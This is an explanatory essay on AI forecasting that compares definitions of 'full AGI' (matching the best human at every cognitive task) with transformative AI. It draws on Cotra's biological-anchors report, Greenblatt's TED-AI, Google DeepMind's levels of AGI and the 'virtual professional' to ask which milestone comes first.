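# AGI as matching the best human at every cognitive task, and whether transformative AI will arrive before it

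## What the question asks and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Either could arrive first, although people often use the two terms as if they marked a single event. A system might remake the economy while still falling short of people at many tasks, or it might match people at everything but change little for a while because it ran slowly, cost too much or never left the laboratory. The gap between TAI and AGI could be widest under the strongest definition of AGI, which is AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as the best human at that task ("full AGI"). A cognitive task here is one that needs no body and that someone could do through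 a computer.

The order matters because a government that treats full AGI as its warning sign will act too late if the transformation comes first. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI imply that we should be concerned mostly with systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. The abstract of their *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* describes a growing consensus that AI that doesn't meet those definitions could still have extreme and long-lasting effects on society.

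Funders also use these dates to decide what to support. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that her employer cared most about whether there was a convincing case for a chance in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Given such a case, a funder can back detailed technical work and make a fair guess at which institutions will build the systems. If the change were 40 to 80 years off, she would have been more drawn to working with high school students, or to funding education that takes a generation to show results. A funder who relied on forecasts of full AGI would therefore choose the wrong programme if transformative AI were due much sooner.

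### Ability and effect

*AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes an early definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The best-known definition now is from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR says the term is commonly used loosely to mean human-level ability or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

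"Most" and "vast majority" are imprecise, and neither specifies which humans the machine has to beat. Google DeepMind researchers published a more explicit scale in 2023. According to METR, it runs from "Emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, up to "Superhuman", which outperforms 100% of skilled humans. Of the definitions METR collects, that top level is closest to full AGI.

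Because the term is used loosely, people now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd considers a definition on which an employer would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and he finds that today's systems clearly fail it. He describes their abilities as very jagged, above human level in some respects and below it in others. He allows that anyone who wants to call Claude Opus 4.6 (an Anthropic model from early 2026) an AGI may do so, since definitions exist to pick out important concepts. On a definition that generous, AGI has arrived without a second industrial revolution, so the definition alone would determine that AGI came before transformative AI. Full AGI is a much harder standard, and showing that a system has broad abilities is not enough to show that it meets it.

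Each of these definitions describes what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by the effects. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* draws this contrast explicitly. But METR also lists definitions of AGI by economic effect. One requires $100 billion in profits, and another, from Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, requires 10% growth in the world economy. The question of which arrives first is substantive only if AGI is defined by ability. If AGI instead meant a certain amount of growth and transformative AI meant a larger amount, AGI would probably come first and there would be little to argue about.

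### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it, roughly and conceptually, as future AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition, which lists several descriptions and counts an AI as transformative if it meets any one of them.

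*Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers who adopted the phrase use it for a smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* to prevent that reading. The piece stresses that the change it means is extremely large, and grants that other people legitimately mean something smaller by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". Transformative AI would very likely precede full AGI if the standard is electricity, but the order is an open question if the standard is the Industrial Revolution.

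Cotra told Filan that defining the technology by its consequences isolates what her organisation cared about and avoids side disputes, such as whether the AI would be one unified program or many, and whether it could have feelings or love. Filan pointed out that the definition gives little idea of what the software would look like, and Cotra agreed. To have something concrete to forecast, she imagined a single trained model, many copies of which would together bring about the transition. The model would be general in its uses but "not necessarily full blown AGI". It could be superhuman at some things, have gaps at others, and be somewhat less capable overall than a person.

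She also called transformative AI "slightly broader" than AGI, and by AGI she meant a program that does everything a human can do as well as a human can. Taken strictly, this means that every AGI is transformative and some transformative systems are not AGI, so transformative AI cannot arrive after AGI. But it is doubtful that every AGI is transformative. That holds only if the AGI is cheap and fast enough for people to use widely, and if they then do so.

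### Tenfold growth

To make "as profound as the Industrial Revolution" measurable, Cotra expressed it as a rate of economic growth. Her estimates appear in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report that uses the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. The factor of ten is based on the rise in world output growth from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% a year after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration would shorten the economy's doubling time from about 25 years to two and a half.

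If an economy doubles in T years at a steady yearly growth rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 25 years means growth of about 2.8% a year, and a doubling time of 2.5 years means about 32%. Because of compounding, the second rate is slightly more than eleven times the first, although the doubling time is exactly ten times shorter. The table also includes Nadella's 10% for comparison.

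| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 32% | 2.5 years | 16 times | 1,024 times |

At the transformative rate, the world economy would grow by as large a percentage in one year as it now does in a decade. Even 10% annual growth, which would be astonishing for the world, is well below that rate.

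Cotra's test for transformative AI is how the software would affect growth if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. In the interview, she described a transformative model as one that would double the economy within a couple of years if it were introduced into the world as it was then. Her forecast therefore estimates when the computation to train such a model becomes affordable. Growth would show up in the statistics later, after an adoption lag, which is the time it takes for AI that can do the work to visibly change the economy. Karnofsky's wording, which refers to AI that precipitates a transition, fits the later date more naturally. So two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether transformative AI or AGI comes first, because one is dating the software and the other is dating its effects.

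Growth is also a poor measure of some changes that most people would call transformative. Suppose that AI gradually took over the running of firms and governments while the world economy grew by only 1% a year. After 150 years the economy would be about 4.4 times its present size, and growth would never have come near Cotra's threshold. Yet by then the AI systems might have determined, perhaps permanently, whose values shaped the world. Much of what worries people about advanced AI is change of this kind, whether it happens quickly or slowly.

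Defenders of the term concede that AI could be transformative without the growth figures behaving as described. They treat the tenfold acceleration as a way to make the idea measurable ("the operationalization I use", in Cotra's words) and keep the comparison with past revolutions as the definition. This preserves the concept but makes it harder to forecast. By total growth alone, the world may already have gone through such a transition. By one critic's estimate, output roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, partly because of computers. A test of acceleration excludes that case, but a looser standard of profound change does not. The tenfold figure is probably best used as a sufficient sign. If growth reaches 32% a year because of AI, transformative AI has arrived. If it does not, there may be no agreed date for the transformation, which would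 make it harder to say whether it came before AGI.

### An early answer

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, started an online discussion by asking people who thought transformative AI was more than 20 years away what they expected from the 2020s. He suspected they foresaw plenty of exciting progress but nothing transformative. One respondent roughly shared Cotra's estimate at the time, about 2050 for transformative AI, but would not give a date for AGI until someone defined the term.

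Kokotajlo proposed a definition of AGI based on Cotra's example of transformative AI, a "virtual professional" that does nearly all the paid work an educated person could do remotely, much faster and at no greater cost. He suggested that AGI could be the same thing "except not necessarily fast and cheap". The respondent placed AGI in that sense "around or a bit later than" transformative AI, so again at about 2050.

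This result is slightly odd, because without the demands for speed and low cost, AGI ought to be easier to build than the virtual professional, and one might expect it sooner. The respondent had made two further assumptions. The first was that AGI has to be a single system, whereas a network of separate AI services that pass work to one another could be transformative. The second was that, since people might never build AGI as Kokotajlo defined it, the date to estimate was when they *could* build it "at reasonable expense and speed". This restored much of the demand for speed and low cost that Kokotajlo had removed.

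As evidence about the future, the exchange is only one person's estimate from before the release of ChatGPT. It is more useful for showing how much the order depends on the definitions. Kokotajlo's AGI only has to do the work of a competent professional, while full AGI has to match the best human at every cognitive task. The stricter definition moves AGI later without changing when transformative AI arrives, so by the respondent's reasoning, full AGI should trail transformative AI by a wider margin.

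Another participant in the discussion preferred to use "AI timelines" for the time when AI fundamentally transforms the world, whether or not anyone had built "an AGI", because that is closer to what people care about. Someone replied that even this is too late for planning, which should focus on the point after which efforts to influence the outcome lose most of their value. That point could pass before economic growth changes at all, for instance if AI tools made weapons of mass destruction easy to build. If so, planners should not wait for either AGI or transformative AI. Which comes first still affects what the years before full AGI will be like, and how much of the upheaval people will face while AI has obvious gaps.

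The possible answers are these:

- Transformative AI comes first, because AI can take over enough tasks to transform the world while it still trails the best people at others.
- Full AGI comes first, because firms, laws and physical infrastructure need years to absorb what AI can already do.
- The two arrive close together because transformation has to wait for abilities that AI still lacks, a view that gains support from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who traces people's usefulness mainly to the way they build up context and learn from their failures as they practise.
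- The two arrive close together because AI that speeds up AI research covers the remaining distance to full AGI in a very short time.
- Only one of them ever arrives, for example because nobody finds it worth the expense to match the best human at the last few tasks.

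## AGI as matching the best human at every cognitive task

How late full AGI arrives depends on how much its definition requires. To put it formally, let q_A(t) be how well the AI performs task t, and let q_h(t) be how well person h performs it. The AI is a full AGI if

q_A(t) ≥ max_h q_h(t) for every cognitive task t,

where the maximum runs over everyone alive. Each task has its own maximum, so the AI's opponent changes from task to task. On an open problem in number theory it has to match the world's best number theorist, and on the translation of a Hungarian poem it has to match somebody else. A human could meet this standard only by being the best in the world at everything, so no human does. An AI could outperform every living person at most tasks and still fall short because a few specialists each beat it at one thing.

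*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar definition in terms of game theory. A superhuman AGI must outperform the human player in at least one game and never do worse in any game, and experts must judge its play to be no worse than average. But the human player is a single representative rational player, so full AGI is harder to achieve wherever some real person plays better than that representative.

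Under this definition, full AGI arrives when AI matches the best human at the last remaining task. If that task isn't mathematics, AI's further progress in mathematics brings AGI closer only if it helps with that task.

### The rival wordings

The closest term in current forecasting is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed it for the point at which human cognitive labour is totally obsolete. He defines it as AI that strictly dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while working at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses the term. Its definition, as Todd quotes it, requires only that the AI be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no condition on speed or cost.

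Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who opposes building such systems, calls his version "full" AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes it as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed top human capability. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that the system can acquire new skills and transfer them to new domains. Aguirre accepts that no human has this kind of intelligence and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of top experts. The formula above doesn't list autonomy as a separate condition, but it requires autonomy if running a long project without help counts as a cognitive task.

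DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also uses the phrase "full AGI", as part of a scale he set out in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Todd reports that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". That is near the start of Legg's range for full AGI and well after his date for minimal AGI, so the two men may expect similar progress but apply the name "AGI" to different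 points in it.

Google DeepMind's published scale, which appears in METR's briefing, comes from *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Legg co-wrote that paper and a later report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which sets a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, a lower bar than most.

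| Definition | Tasks covered | Human standard | Speed, cost and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGI | Every cognitive task | Best person at each task | None |
| Aguirre: "full" AGI | Essentially all | Top experts | Autonomous; learns and transfers skills |
| Greenblatt: TED-AI | Virtually all | Strictly better than top experts | At least twice as fast, at most five times the cost |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | Virtually all | At least equal to top experts | None |
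| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Most | Median skilled adult | Potential is enough, without deployment |
| Morris and colleagues: ASI | Wide range | Better than all humans | Potential is enough, without deployment |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Virtually all | Better than large groups of experts | Roughly ten times faster or more |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | Ten core abilities | Well-educated adult | Speed is one of the ten abilities |

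### Every task, or virtually every task

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the project's definition is useless until someone specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, since 99% is much harder to reach than 98%.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose that cognitive work divides into 100 families of tasks and that an AI has an independent 98% chance of matching the best human in each. The probability that it matches all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the definition allows two failures, the probability rises to about 68%, and if it allows five, to about 98%. The system's chance of qualifying therefore depends heavily on how a forecaster treats a handful of families. To have an even chance of matching all 100, the AI would need a 99.3% chance in each. With 1,000 independent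 families at 98% each, the probability of matching them all falls to about two in a billion.

Many real tasks depend on the same abilities, so an AI's chances of success on them are not independent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory together. A system that cannot form long-term memories will fail at many jobs for that one reason, and a single improvement could fix most of those failures. Suppose the 100 families fall into ten groups, and the AI either matches the best humans throughout a group or fails throughout it. If the AI has an independent 98% chance of matching them in each group, the probability of matching everything is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If one shared ability decided every case, the probability would be 98%, the highest possible given a 98% chance for each group.

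It is uncertain how much correlation to expect. IQ tests work because people who are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others, but this may not be true of machines. In 2003 a program of about 960 lines of code scored above the human average on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. Gaps in specialised knowledge are probably less correlated than gaps in memory or vision, since learning the quirks of one factory may teach an AI little about another. Correlation raises the 13% figure, perhaps by a lot, but it helps least with the obscure tasks that are likely to come last.

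One reply to the objection is to state the share of tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a way to calculate it. For each family of tasks, an evaluator subtracts the experts' average quality from the AI's and divides by the standard error of the difference. The AI wins the family if the result is at least 2, and its "coverage" is the share of families it wins. A forecaster could then define "virtually all" as 95% coverage. But this tests for superiority, so an AI exactly as good as the experts in every family would win only about 2% of them, by luck. A test of parity would have to show that the AI is worse by no more than a small, stated amount.

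Morris and colleagues do not specify what percentage of tasks a system must master to count as general. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since broad but imperfect generality already has large effects and individual people also perform unevenly across tasks. Their scale treats breadth only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead.

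In Legg's test, a system first has to pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its details then spend months looking for something it cannot do, and if they find nothing, it qualifies. For a standard that covers every cognitive task, this seems better than using a percentage, because no list of tasks can be complete. To test for full AGI, however, the teams would need to include the leading specialists in every field, and failing to find a weakness would still be strong evidence rather than proof.

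### Best, expert or typical human

Morris and colleagues define the levels above the lowest by percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Exceptional". They compare an AI only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English prose against that of fluent, literate adults. Even the 99th percentile is some way below the best human, since 10,000 of every million people with a skill are above it. Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level, "Superhuman", artificial superintelligence (ASI). Google DeepMind therefore uses "superintelligence" for much of what full AGI requires, although full AGI only has to match the best human.

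Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for roughly median human ability and "ASI" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They place a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks between the two. Full AGI also belongs there, since it has to match the best individual at each task but not whole research fields.

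Measuring the best human is also difficult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose scoring AI and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The highest profile they describe puts the system at the 99th percentile on all ten. They mention a stronger test, in which the system equals or beats the top scorer in the sample on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

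The top score also depends on how many people take the test. If an ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Champions have usually trained for years, and a random sample will contain almost none of them. A high score for a whole faculty can hide a failure at one task within it. An AI could beat everyone in the sample on all ten faculties and still fall short of full AGI.

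Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately use a weaker standard. They aim to measure abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills. They describe the result as human-level AI and do not offer it as a predictor of automation. A system could meet their standard while specialists still did better in their own fields, so their AGI is a poor stand-in for full AGI in any argument about whether transformative AI will arrive first.

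### What counts as a cognitive task

Most definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues take "cognitive" to mean non-physical, and they include metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Greenblatt counts any task a person could do through remote work, including many that people don't usually consider intellectual, such as navigating a website or flying a drone from a screen. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. If so, slow progress in robotics could delay full AGI even though the definition excludes physical tasks.

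In its history of the term, jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether cognitive tasks include writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. Poetry is a problem for this definition because readers don't agree on how to rank poems, so there is no agreed best human to match. Some work also has value because a human does it, and Todd excludes such work when he describes AI that can do most remote jobs. Taken literally, "every cognitive task" even includes describing one's own childhood from memory, which nobody else can do as well. A usable definition of full AGI has to exclude tasks that depend on private memories or on being done by a human. Otherwise full AGI could never arrive, and transformative AI would come first by definition.

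### Tools, time and job-specific knowledge

A reader of Todd's essay was sceptical of any definition based on human ability. The reader pointed out that an expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and that the software package Mathematica adds a good deal more. Genewein and colleagues see the same difficulty, since better technology and education keep raising what people can do. At the extreme, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task.

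The usual reply is to specify the conditions for comparing people with machines. Greenblatt allows his experts only the AI that was available by January 2023, so that AI is not compared with itself. Genewein and colleagues give their groups of experts the technology of 2010. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and access to the same external tools. Morris and colleagues think the choice of conditions may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

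The choice of which tools human experts may use could move the date of full AGI by years. If their tools are frozen, full AGI arrives when AI can do what people once did without it. If they may use the newest AI, their performance improves with each model, and full AGI arrives only when they add nothing to what the AI does alone. Genewein and colleagues consider defining ASI against experts who use AI, but prefer their own definition, partly because the alternative could set the bar much higher. The objection that human ability is an arbitrary standard is therefore a good reason to specify the date of the tools and a time limit for the task. Once a definition specifies both, human ability is no more arbitrary than any other standard.

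Job-specific knowledge is harder to handle. A commenter replying to Greenblatt described engineers deep in the AI chip supply chain who know their own operations in great detail. AI might be able to take over such a job after a month of learning and help from the engineer, but not on its first day. Many jobs could be like this, most of them not worth automating. TED-AI might then arrive long after AI seemed as able as a top expert and had overtaken people at everything important.

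Greenblatt accepted that his definition had left this open. He now means that an employer would strictly prefer the AI to any human expert, ignoring narrow job-specific experience. The commenter had suggested something similar, based on Tom Davidson's idea of "readily" automatable tasks, which organisations could profitably hand to AI within a year if they made it a priority. The commenter thought a year was too long when milestones may be only months apart. He or she also doubted the profit condition, because AI labour might be so valuable elsewhere that it made sense to leave people in some of their old jobs.

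Greenblatt's amendment makes TED-AI a better measure of ability, but it moves the term further from full AGI. A new human expert also needs time to learn a job, so it seems fair to allow the AI a similar period. But the best human at a job usually has years of experience, and the literal formula requires the AI to match that too. Obscure know-how could therefore delay full AGI for a long time without delaying much else.

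### One system or many, and at what price

The definition refers to a single AI. If a collection of systems could qualify, each task would need only one system that matches the best human, and a large enough set of specialist programs could meet that standard. With software that sends each task to the right program, the collection behaves like one system. Burnell and colleagues would test it as one system, including its built-in tools and any calls it makes to other AI systems, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. The difference between a single AI and a collection still matters for work that needs several skills at once, such as running a company, where separate specialists might fail.

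This definition doesn't include speed or cost, so an AI that took a month and a million dollars to match the best human at each task would still be a full AGI. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They note that a system that books a flight in a minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. Greenblatt includes both speed and cost because he wants to mark the point at which human labour becomes obsolete.

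His cost condition first required the AI to cost half as much as a human. He then saw that once AI dominated, wages would fall and computing prices would rise until employers were closer to indifferent between the two, so he changed the limit to five times the human cost. The commenter answered that human labour isn't totally obsolete if people can still do some tasks at a fifth of the price. The commenter added that because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system that cost only five times as much as a human at its worst task would be far superhuman at most others. Likewise, by the time an AI matches the best human at its weakest task, it will probably have passed the best humans at almost everything else, so AI is likely to become powerful before full AGI arrives.

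### Claims that AGI already exists

People have said for some years that AGI is already here. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and carry out many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that AGI requires performance as well as generality, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet qualify.

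People made these claims again in early 2026, about much stronger models. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Others on X made similar claims about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

Todd's answer was no. He granted that the models were superhuman at reading and recalling text and at expert level on coding tasks lasting several hours. But he thought nearly anyone could outdo them at projects lasting longer than about two days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He thought they were similarly weak at navigating visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them and learning from long experience. Some people reply that the models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd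 thought some of the gaps were in the raw skills. Even if they weren't, he said, we wouldn't have AGI until someone built the scaffolding.

Cotra came to a similar conclusion in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine profitably. She attributed such failures to weak on-the-job learning and flexible long-term memory, which hurt AI on long, open-ended projects even where it beat experts at tasks done in one go.

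These examples describe the models of early 2026, and some may soon be out of date. Genewein and colleagues credit more recent systems with a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. They still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", even though their standard is only the median human. Full AGI is easier to rule out, because one task at which a person clearly does better is enough. OpenAI's definition is harder to apply because it requires weighing up the whole economy, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a system meets it.

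Todd also worries that if people are told AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for more capable systems. Cotra cares less about the label and tries to avoid it. She finds that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently, so a forecast that uses them can hide a deep disagreement.

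Cotra proposes a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Unlike full AGI, it includes physical work and requires companies to have deployed the systems throughout that supply chain. Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say we already have AGI to find that forecast absurd, which she sees as a reason to prefer this milestone as a target.

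## The virtual professional compared with full AGI

The virtual professional, an AI that could do nearly all paid remote work, comes from Part 1 of Cotra's 2020 report. Kokotajlo's 2021 discussion, *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, sums up the other conditions for a virtual professional as "superhuman speed and subhuman cost".

Cotra described a less capable system to Filan, which she called a virtual human. It would do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought even this would be transformative, calling it "sufficient if not quite necessary". By that account, the extra speed in the report's example isn't essential. But she thought a system far below human level on many dimensions would not be transformative, at least if it were trained at that time.

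It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a professional, whereas a developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can buy. An economy with virtual professionals could therefore add skilled workers about as fast as it adds computers, and those workers could design better computers, software and robots. But there is a lot of work they could not do. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a database of US occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Cotra's claim therefore depends on growth not stalling for lack of physical labour.

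### What it did in Cotra's forecast

Cotra used the virtual professional to estimate how much computing power a transformative model would need. The human brain can do a professional's work, so she started from a colleague's central estimate of its computing power, about 10^15 operations per second. She divided this by ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less powerful and less general than a person. She then multiplied by about 100 because human designs, such as cameras, tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, such as eyes. The resulting model would use about ten times her best guess for the brain's computing power.

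Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how she turned this into a forecast. She put 65% of the weight on three estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network of that size, with midpoints from about 10^32 to 10^37 operations. She put another 25% on estimates based on evolution, a human lifetime of learning and the size of the genome, and the last 10% on the possibility that all of these were much too low. After adding forecasts of computing prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending, she estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

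Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note releasing her report, that the numbers were still "very much in flux". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

The forecast is poor evidence about the gap between transformative AI and full AGI. It accounts for the difference between a virtual human and a merely transformative model only through Cotra's tenfold reduction in the computation required. She assumed that computing prices would halve about every 2.5 years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends make affordable computation double about 1.3 times a year. Until they levelled off, needing ten times as much computation would add a delay of about two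 and a half years, and needing a hundred times as much would add about five.

Full AGI would take more than a virtual human, but the brain offers no obvious way to estimate how much more. A great mathematician's brain is about the same size as anyone else's, and no brain has ever held the skills of every champion at once. Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological estimates under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. Both Astral Codex Ten and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describe her result as a forecast of AGI. The gap between her date for transformative AI and someone else's date for full AGI may therefore mostly reflect their different forecasting methods.

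### The five differences

Let p be a competent professional, and let c and s stand for the cost and speed of doing a task. A virtual professional has to satisfy

q_A(t) ≥ q_p(t), c_A(t) ≤ c_p(t) and s_A(t) well above s_p(t) for nearly every task t in paid remote work.

The formula for full AGI contains neither c nor s.

| | Virtual professional | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Nearly all paid remote work | Every cognitive task, paid or unpaid |
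| Skill | Competent professional | Best living person at each task |
| Speed | Much faster than a person | No separate condition |
| Cost | No more than a person | No condition |
| One system or many | One model in Cotra's forecast, but several could do the work | One system |

Full AGI requires more breadth and skill than a virtual professional does. A virtual professional could be bad at cryptic crosswords or composing fugues, since hardly anyone does either for a living. On the scale in Keep the Future Human, it would count as "human-competitive", the grade for systems that match a typical professional across a broad range of tasks. That is two grades below Aguirre's "full" AGI, with "expert-competitive" in between.

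The virtual professional is the stricter standard on speed and cost, although full AGI also requires speed on some tasks. To match the best simultaneous interpreter, a system has to keep up with the speaker, and a negotiator who takes a week over each reply will lose most deals. No task requires a low cost in the same way, so the two standards differ most clearly on cost.

### Why neither implies the other

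A system that matched every human champion but cost $10,000 for each hour of human work it replaced would be a full AGI. A few buyers would pay, such as a drug company stuck on a valuable molecule, but nobody would use it to answer customers' emails or prepare ordinary tax returns. At that price, $100 billion a year would buy ten million hours of work, equivalent to 5,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year. A report on AI takeoff from Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about AGI at the level of human professionals, which could automate nearly all cognitive labour "if we can run enough AGIs".

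Now suppose a system costs $10 an hour on the same measure, works many times faster than a person and does the job of a good accountant, programmer or paralegal. It is a virtual professional but not a full AGI, because the best mathematicians, novelists and negotiators all beat it. The same $100 billion would buy the work of five million people. Most employers never hire the best person in the world at anything, so it would matter little to them that the top experts outperform the system.

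The owners of the expensive system could make it cheaper to run by having those 5,000 experts develop cheaper chips and more efficient software. Even without the experts' help, the cost would fall from $10,000 to $100 in a little over eight years if Cotra's assumptions about prices and algorithms also held for running a model. So full AGI could come first and transform little for some years, but that would be unlikely to last for many decades.

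A virtual professional might be more capable than it looks, because speed can make up for some lack of skill. If it thinks fifty times faster than a person, it can put nearly a year of thought into a proof that is due in a week. Speed would help with work that rewards checking and repeated attempts. It would help less with a novel, where a hundred competent drafts may not lead to a great one, and hardly at all in a negotiation, where the other side sets the pace. A virtual professional would probably match champions at some tasks despite its ordinary skill, while still losing to them at others.

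### Kokotajlo's middle definition

Both of these systems would qualify as AGI in Kokotajlo's sense, which drops the virtual professional's conditions on speed and cost. The cheap one does professional work, and the expensive one does it at least as well as any professional. AGI in his sense therefore can't arrive later than either of the other two kinds of system, provided that all three definitions treat collections of systems in the same way.

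The virtual professional could easily arrive before full AGI, but not before AGI as Kokotajlo defines it. Under his definition, transformative AI comes first only if it arrives by another route, for example through a system with gaps that would disqualify it as a professional.

A true virtual professional may follow soon after Kokotajlo's AGI. Language models already write far faster than people, and usually for much less money. But costs rise when a model reasons at length or makes many attempts in parallel, so the first AI to do a whole professional job could be expensive for a while. Going from matching a competent professional to matching the best person alive seems likely to take longer, because it raises the standard at every task and adds all the tasks that nobody pays for. If so, AGI would arrive slightly earlier under Kokotajlo's definition than under the virtual professional definition,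 and later by a larger margin under the strong definition.

### Later relatives

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It describes an AI agent that a company could take on much like a new employee. The agent would learn the job, message colleagues, use the company's software and work independently for weeks to complete a project. Being "drop-in" matters for adoption because the company would not have to reorganise its work around the AI. The term has no fixed threshold. One online commenter applied it to AI that could replace half of all remote workers, but thought that replacing even a tenth would change a lot.

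*In what year will we have AGI*, a question written for a prediction market, uses the drop-in remote worker as its standard for AGI. Its author wanted to test for truly human-level mental ability without allowing a "yes" on a technicality, and to leave room for AGI arriving "without the world necessarily turning upside-down". Cotra would expect a very similar system to transform the world. They disagree about the system's effects, so no definition will settle the disagreement.

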